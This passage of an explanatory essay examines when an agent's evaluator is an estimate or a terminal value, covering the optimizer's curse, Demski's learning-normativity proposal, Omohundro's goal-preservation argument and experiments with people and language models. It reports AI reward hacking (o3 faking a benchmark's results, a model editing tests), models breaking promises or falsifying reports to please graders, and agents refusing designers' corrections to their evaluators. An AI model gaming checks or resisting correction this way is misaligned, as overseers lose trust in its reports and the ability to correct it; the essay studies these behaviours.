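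How many plans an agent can safely compare depends on what it knows about the odd ones. If it knows only how common they are and how bad they are, it should compare six, for an expected value of 0.66. If it also has an independent check that catches nine out of ten odd plans, it can compare about 40 and expect roughly 1.75. If it can recognize every odd plan, it can compare 1,000 and expect 3.24. That would be easy in this example, because the agent could ignore any score above 10, which a sound plan practically never gets. In real cases, faulty plans may get ordinary scores and be harder to recognize.

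The more an agent relies on a mistaken belief, the more dangerous the mistake is. The Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse depends on a prior, the agent's beliefs before it sees any scores, and Turner quotes a warning that a wide search will tend to find and magnify any flaw in that prior. Suppose the agent thinks that only one plan in 100,000 is odd, when the true figure is one in 1,000. It will calculate that it should compare about 300 plans and expect a result of about 2.6, but the real average is about −24. A flawed correction can still be better than none, since the agent would get −62 if it trusted its scores completely and compared 1,000 plans.

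### Judging with a faulty judge

All of this knowledge depends on the agent's own judgment, because the agent has to decide which trials were fair, which regrets to take seriously and whether the theorem applies. If that judgment is faulty, the agent seems to have moved the problem without solving it.

The circle is often harmless. Someone may know that their jokes seem funnier to them late at night than they really are, and so wait until morning to send one. They use the same brain for both judgments, but the fault affects one much more than the other. An agent can correct itself this way whenever the fault doesn't affect the judgments it uses for checking. Value-child's surgery doesn't meet this condition, because the same ignorance affects both the plan and the check.

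Shah's AI is a harder case. It must decide whether its cheaper, less pure stones still count as diamonds. Shah says one could describe it as unintentionally searching for errors in its own concept of a diamond, and then having to defend the concept against that search. The AI can already measure the impurities exactly, so a laboratory test can't settle how much impurity is too much, and the AI has only its own concept to consult.

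Turner's defender suggested that the AI might look for other savings that don't raise the question. It might also refuse to change its standard today, because the change could eventually lead to a universe full of things it now considers clearly not diamonds.

The worry about later changes is reasonable. Suppose the AI accepts any stone that is at least 99.9% as pure as the last kind it accepted. Each step passes the test, but after 700 steps about half of the stone could be something else. If the AI compares each new stone with its original standard, it will stop long before then. But the original standard can be wrong too. An AI that began by requiring pure carbon would have to reject nearly every natural diamond, since almost all contain traces of nitrogen or other elements, and it would probably have good reason to relax that standard.

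The AI can therefore reason from its own clear cases on both sides and from whatever made it care about diamonds in the first place. If these support accepting 99.9% purity and rejecting 50%, it can correct an evaluator that treats the two alike. They may not settle whether 99.5% is enough. The defender guessed, with little confidence, that the AI would tolerate roughly as much impurity as it thought essential when it first formed the concept. In setting that threshold, the AI seems to be deciding what to value rather than finding an error.

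### Learning when any feedback may be wrong

An agent might break the circle if it had a standard it could trust completely. Demski's *Learning Normativity* asks how a machine could learn without one. His main example is children learning a language. The people around them make mistakes, their teachers are sometimes wrong, and grammar rules have exceptions. No text, rule or person defines correct usage perfectly, yet nearly everyone learns it, and some learn to write better than their teachers.

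Demski concludes from this that the machine must be able to treat any single piece of feedback as a possible mistake. A trainer might say that a picture is 90% likely to show a cat, or indicate only how strongly a label should count, so that later evidence can outweigh the label. The machine should also be able to reinterpret earlier feedback. It might learn that its trainer gives worse feedback just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes means "bad".

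The same doubts apply to whatever rule the machine uses to learn from feedback. If people can't write down what they value, they can have the machine learn it, but then they have to write down how it should learn. They can have it learn that too, and so on without end. Demski thinks each step gains something but leaves a similar problem one level up. He proposes a single learner that covers all the levels. What it learned at one level, such as a preference for simple explanations, would then carry over to the others.

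Demski also wants trainers to be able to criticize how the machine reached an answer, as well as the answer itself. This matters if the agent concludes that sending the reward is itself what satisfies people. Trainers can't refute that idea with rewards, but they could still tell the machine to stop reasoning that way. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* explains that adding a separate overseer to receive such criticism and adjust the rest of the machine isn't enough, because nobody could then correct the overseer's own reasoning, which is just as likely to go wrong.

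To show that the requirements aren't impossible to meet, Demski outlines a design based on the *quantilizer*, an agent that doesn't rely fully on its scores. A quantilizer starts with a source of plans that are rarely disastrous and chooses at random from the top-scoring few per cent, instead of taking the plan with the highest score. If the agent in the earlier example chose at random from the top-scoring fifth of all its possible plans, it would have a 1 in 200 chance of picking an odd one, no matter how many plans there were. Its expected value would be about 0.9, higher than it could get by taking the top-scoring plan from any number of plans.

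Demski's version also learns the scoring rule, the source of plans and the percentage. Each candidate package contains an output and its own version of all three. The system takes the scoring rule from one package, the source from another and the percentage from a third, and uses them to choose a new package. It repeats this through many levels, until adding a level no longer changes the mix of packages. Then it draws a package from that mix and uses its output. Trainers can give feedback on any part of this, including the packages' rules for scoring one another.

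Demski himself says the design has serious gaps. Its method for turning feedback into changes is fixed, so it can't learn to interpret its trainers better in the full sense he wanted. Harmful packages in the starting mix could also select harmless-looking successors that carry subtle bugs, then disappear before anyone could correct them. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he fixed some of the formal problems and began to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong place to start.

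A deeper difficulty is that if an idea includes a view about which ideas to trust, the machine's trust in that idea can depend on the idea itself. New evidence that changes its trust in some ideas then also changes its trust in the ideas they support or count against. Demski finds it quite unclear how this should work, and it seems to conflict with Bayes' rule. One reader thought a few people working part-time could probably solve the problem, perhaps with a component that reads a log of the machine's thoughts and can modify everything, including itself. But the reader saw a risk that the machine would remove its own ability to make further good changes.

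Demski's proposal is unfinished, but it helps with the charge of circularity. A learner can improve without an unquestionable standard, as children do. But Demski stresses that a system able to reinterpret its feedback could also reinterpret it badly, so it has to start in a state where its early interpretations are mostly right. If an agent's first judgments are bad enough, it may use all its later reflection to confirm them.

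### Why reflection protects a terminal evaluator

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification and their utility measurement systems from corruption. Suppose someone offers to replace the evaluator with one that gives odd plans −100. If the old evaluator is terminal, odd plans are worth 100 to the agent, and it can expect 64.42 from comparing 1,000 plans, as the table shows. With the new evaluator, it would avoid odd plans and get only 3.24 by its present standard. A reflective agent therefore refuses the replacement, as the "realistic" agent of Everitt and colleagues does when its designers try to correct it. It may also guard against accidents that would have the same effect.

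Omohundro discusses some exceptions, in which a system would want to modify its utility function. For example, an agent that expects blackmail might gain by rewriting its function so that it would hate to give in, if the blackmailers could tell it had done so. It would make this change because it expects a better outcome by the standards of its old function.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An agent fails at instrumental rationality when it has a goal and doesn't take the means to it. If it drops the goal, it no longer has that goal to fail at. So someone who gives up wanting to be a pianist isn't irrational to stop practising.

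This may be right about what rationality requires, but it isn't meant to predict what agents will do. It makes less difference to a planner that scores whole futures by its current evaluator. When such a planner considers dropping its goal, it still has the goal, so the future in which it drops it scores badly. It will keep the goal because of how it chooses, whether or not dropping it would be irrational. A planner that scored only the next moment might have no reason to care which goal it had afterwards.

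### Repair or change of values

The same edit to an evaluator can repair it for one agent but change another agent's values. Suppose the designers add a test for carbon to the evaluator that scores stones by their sparkle. If the agent had been using sparkle as a sign of carbon, the edit brings its scores closer to what it already cared about, so it has reason to welcome the edit. If it valued sparkle for its own sake, the edit gives it a different aim.

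Even a terminal evaluator can need repair. Suppose the designers of the agent in the diamond example offer to fix its scoring program so that the plan with the jamming symbols no longer makes it return 5,000. That plan is worth 0 by the agent's own rule, and after the fix the agent would buy 40 look-alikes instead. An agent that values stones should accept, as long as it considers the offer before it finds the jamming plan.

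A change is a repair if it improves the agent's scores by a standard the agent already had, and a change of values if it replaces that standard. The agent's approval afterwards can't be the test, because the AI that lowers its standard of purity in 700 small steps approves of every stone it ends up making. Approval beforehand is better evidence but still not conclusive, since a faulty evaluator may be why the agent approves.

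The distinction is harder to apply to an agent with several motives. Turner thinks that the trick by which a person's desire for luxury prevails over their altruism should disappear in an agent smart enough to arrange a bargain among its values. Judged by altruism, such a bargain would repair the fault that made the trick possible, though it might be a loss judged by the desire for luxury. Whether it repairs the agent as a whole depends on whether the agent already had a standard for weighing the two motives, since otherwise the bargain creates that standard.

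## Telling an estimate from a terminal value by behaviour

An agent that takes sparkle as a sign of carbon and an agent that values sparkle for its own sake both buy the look-alikes, so an observer can't tell them apart by those purchases. Their behaviour should differ only when someone gives them new information or a new kind of choice. The table lists four ways to do this.

| Test | Agent that takes sparkle as a sign of carbon | Agent that values sparkle for its own sake |
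|---|---|---|
| Explain that the top-scoring stones contain no carbon | Drops the plan to buy them | Buys them anyway |
| Offer to test stones for carbon, for a fee | Pays, if the result could change what it buys | Pays nothing |
| Offer a new evaluator that scores stones by their carbon | Accepts | Refuses |
| Offer dull diamonds or sparkling glass, correctly labelled | Takes the diamonds | Takes the glass |

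For the second test, we can work out how much each agent should pay. Suppose an agent can have either ten certified diamonds or a batch of 40 sparkling stones. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the whole batch is diamond and a 40% chance that it is all glass. If the agent cares about carbon, the batch is worth 24 diamonds on average, so it takes the batch. If it could test the batch first, it would take the certified stones whenever the batch turned out to be glass, and expect

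0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28

It should therefore give up as many as four diamonds for the test. An agent that values sparkle gets 40 points from the batch either way, so the test is worth nothing to it.

### How the tests can mislead

An explanation can change an agent's forecast as well as its view of its scores. If someone tells the sparkle-lover that glass goes cloudy within a year, it may drop the plan too, because it now expects less sparkle. An agent that does care about carbon may keep the plan because it didn't understand or believe the explanation.

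Refusing to pay for a carbon test proves little about what an agent values. If the certified diamonds weren't on offer, the agent that cares about carbon would also refuse, because the result couldn't lead it to anything better than the batch. Paying for the test doesn't settle the question either, since the agent that cares about sparkle might pay if diamonds keep their sparkle longer than glass.

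The third test relies on the tendency of reflective agents to protect their terminal goals. But an agent with an estimating evaluator will also refuse a replacement evaluator if it distrusts the supplier, and an agent with a terminal evaluator may accept one because it expects its designers to switch it off for refusing.

The fourth test seems to me the best because it puts the two possible aims in conflict, but it works only if the agent knows that they conflict. For example, an agent that cares about carbon will take the glass if it believes the glass is diamond. An agent that knows someone is testing it may also choose whatever it thinks the tester wants to see.

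All four tests need a named target, so they can rule out particular targets but can't prove that an evaluator is terminal. An agent that ignores carbon might still be using sparkle to estimate beauty or resale value. A positive result is more informative. If an agent pays for carbon tests and takes dull diamonds over bright glass, it very probably cares about carbon, though perhaps only as a means to something else.

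### People who break rules they endorse

Savage reversed one of his choices between gambles and said he had corrected an error, but he was a single subject with a theory to defend. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, put 110 people, mostly undergraduates, in a similar position.

The subjects first saw abstract rules for choosing between lotteries. One rule was transitivity, which requires anyone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. For each rule, the subjects decided whether to let it determine a choice or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between actual lotteries, which the researchers had selected because people tend to break the rules in such choices. Finally, the subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. One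 randomly selected decision determined how much money they received.

About 85% of subjects accepted each of the six standard rules, which economists call axioms. This is a small-scale version of the third test, since these people let a rule replace their own judgment. But subjects who accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, a difference that could be chance.

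Subjects who want to please the experimenter might accept any rule and then revise their choices to fit it. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that someone who picks A over B and B over C must pick C over A. Only about 10% of subjects accepted these opposite rules. The wording on the final screen also didn't suggest which side of a conflict to change.

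| What subjects did about a conflict | Axioms (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

The subjects favoured the axioms much more than the opposite rules, so a wish to please can't explain the whole result. When their lottery choices conflicted with an axiom, they treated the choice as something they could get wrong nearly half the time. An agent whose evaluator makes estimates should behave this way, although some subjects may simply have liked being consistent.

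The conflicts that subjects left in place are harder to interpret. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) takes persistence to imply that people regard breaking the axiom as rational and do it on purpose. One of the questions makes me doubt this. It offered these two lotteries:

- Lottery A: a 10% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $9 and an 85% chance of $9.75.
- Lottery B: a 5% chance of $1.25, a 5% chance of $1.50 and a 90% chance of $9.75.

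If we arrange each lottery as 100 tickets from the lowest prize to the highest, B pays at least as much as A on every ticket and more on ten of them. Yet 59 of the roughly 99 subjects who had accepted the relevant axiom chose A. After seeing the conflict, 20 of them changed their choice, 11 dropped the axiom and 27 changed nothing, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix. Those 27 people probably did not value having less money.

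Some subjects may not have understood the explanation, and others may have been tired. In a version of the experiment where making their own choice cost subjects $1, they left 33% of conflicts in place at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last. In the main version the rise was smaller, from 31% to 40%, and could be chance.

The experiment also included something close to the second test. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked subjects whether they would rather have an extra dollar or have their revised choices count towards their payment, and 46% would give up the dollar for at least one axiom. A dollar is substantial here, because the lotteries in a question differed in expected value by less than $1.75 on average. But the subjects were paying for a chance to act on the explanation, which they received whether they paid or not.

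### When arguments work in both directions

An online follow-up with 500 people tested the independence axiom. Under this axiom, if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportions. Subjects who had broken the axiom changed their lottery choices in 31% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 24%. The figures for the opposite rule were almost the same, at 31% and 22%. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online subjects pay less attention, and they may well be right, but we still can't tell from these revisions whether people saw the axiom as a better guide than its opposite.

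The subjects also took a test of questions that tempt people to give a quick, wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices in 36% of conflicts with the independence axiom and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. If revising a choice showed that someone had understood their mistake, we might expect the better reasoners to revise more often.

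Some psychologists have proposed that people accept a correct norm more readily the better they understand it, so that acceptance counts in the norm's favour. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, saw little evidence that this idea works for choosing between rival norms. The online results give it little support.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether arguments would change people's choices. They gave 29 subjects hypothetical choices like the ones in which Savage had broken his own axiom, which says to ignore any part of two gambles that is the same in both. Subjects who had broken the axiom read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for breaking it. When they chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that the small number of revisions suggests subjects in such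 experiments don't just do what the experimenter seems to want.

Experimenters have since repeated this test with 147 people and real money. At first, 60 of them broke the axiom, and 32 of those followed it after reading the argument in its favour. But of the 87 who followed it at first, 33 broke it after reading the argument against it, so the total who broke it went from 60 to 61.

These results reveal a weakness in the first test. Many people changed their minds after an explanation, but almost equal numbers moved in each direction. An observer who had shown everyone only the argument for the axiom would have concluded that people who break it often recognize a mistake. To find out whether an agent is correcting an estimate, it would help to give the agent a bad argument as well as a good one and see whether it can tell them apart.

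### Language models that know they are cheating

Language models can discuss their own plans, so researchers can ask them about a plan that has exploited a scoring system. In these experiments, however, the scoring systems were external graders, such as programs that test the code a model writes. The experiments didn't isolate any model's internal evaluator, so the results are only indirect evidence about internal evaluators. A model that games an external grader may have an internal evaluator that works perfectly and favours getting high grades, much as evaluation-child aimed for a high rating from his model of his mother.

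In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests on models including OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, it wrote code that returned the correct answer from the scoring system's memory and stopped the system from measuring the real running time. METR then asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten.

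This resembles the first test, except that o3 seems to have needed no explanation. METR also tried giving the correction in advance by adding instructions to another task, either to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat. It ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs, including 14 of the 20 in which the task was supposed to help scientists with research that had real consequences.

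So o3 probably wasn't using the score as an estimate of what the user wanted, or it would have dropped the plan once it recognized the difference. That doesn't show that it valued the score for its own sake. METR's tests gave o3 no reward for high scores, and METR thinks the model had learned to cheat during training, when cheating earned rewards. It could have been following a habit, without rating the plan by anything like a score. METR also suggests that models may treat such tasks as games where unusual solutions are part of the challenge. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

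The ten answers of "no" are also weak evidence about what o3 valued. Developers train models to disapprove of cheating, so a disavowal may come from that training and have little connection to whatever produced the plan. The question was also about the user's intention, which o3 could describe truthfully whatever it valued itself. Someone who cheats at cards can truthfully say that the other players wouldn't like it and still be pleased with the result.

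Newer models cheat too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

### Setting the grader against the developer

Højmark and colleagues ran a version of the fourth test that doesn't rely on a model's self-reports. A model that aims to please its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore made models believe that the grader rewarded something other than what the developers intended.

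The researchers trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what each party preferred but not how any AI had behaved. They did not put these preferences in the instructions because models sometimes recognize a conflict presented that way as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

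Teaching a model about one party at a time didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for instance, read that European law required a certain style of code, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. So the researchers trained two copies of each model, with the preferences reversed. In one copy, the grader G favours some feature f and the developers D oppose it. In the other, the developers favour it and the grader opposes it. If R is how often a copy's work shows the feature, the model's leaning towards the grader is

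R(G for f, D against f) − R(G against f, D for f)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers used an odds-based version of this formula, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further.

The researchers tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They think this model had learned what it was trained to do less well than the others had.

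They then examined versions of o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
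|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. In tests of coding style, the model also tended to favour the grader more as training went on, while how it weighed the other parties against each other changed much less.

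Training a model to cheat has a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit the tests that check its code. On a trivial question of style, it leaned towards the grader by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the model seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

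This is good evidence that the late version of o3 wasn't treating the grader's approval as an estimate of what its developers wanted. When it believed that the two conflicted, it usually followed the grader. But Højmark and colleagues say that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. It might help to repeat the test after teaching the model that a grader's verdict no longer affects anything, and see whether it still tries to please the grader. A model that wanted approval only as a means would have no reason to.

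The study has other limits. The evidence that the leaning grows during training comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs. Future models may also notice that someone has implanted a belief and hide how they would act on it.

Some research looks inside the models instead of at their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers found an internal representation of the grader in the company's model Claude Fable 5. When they weakened its influence, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This representation is closer to an internal evaluator than anything in the model's output. But a representation of what the grader rewards could also be part of the world model, used to predict the grader's reaction, while something else in the model determines how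 much that reaction matters.
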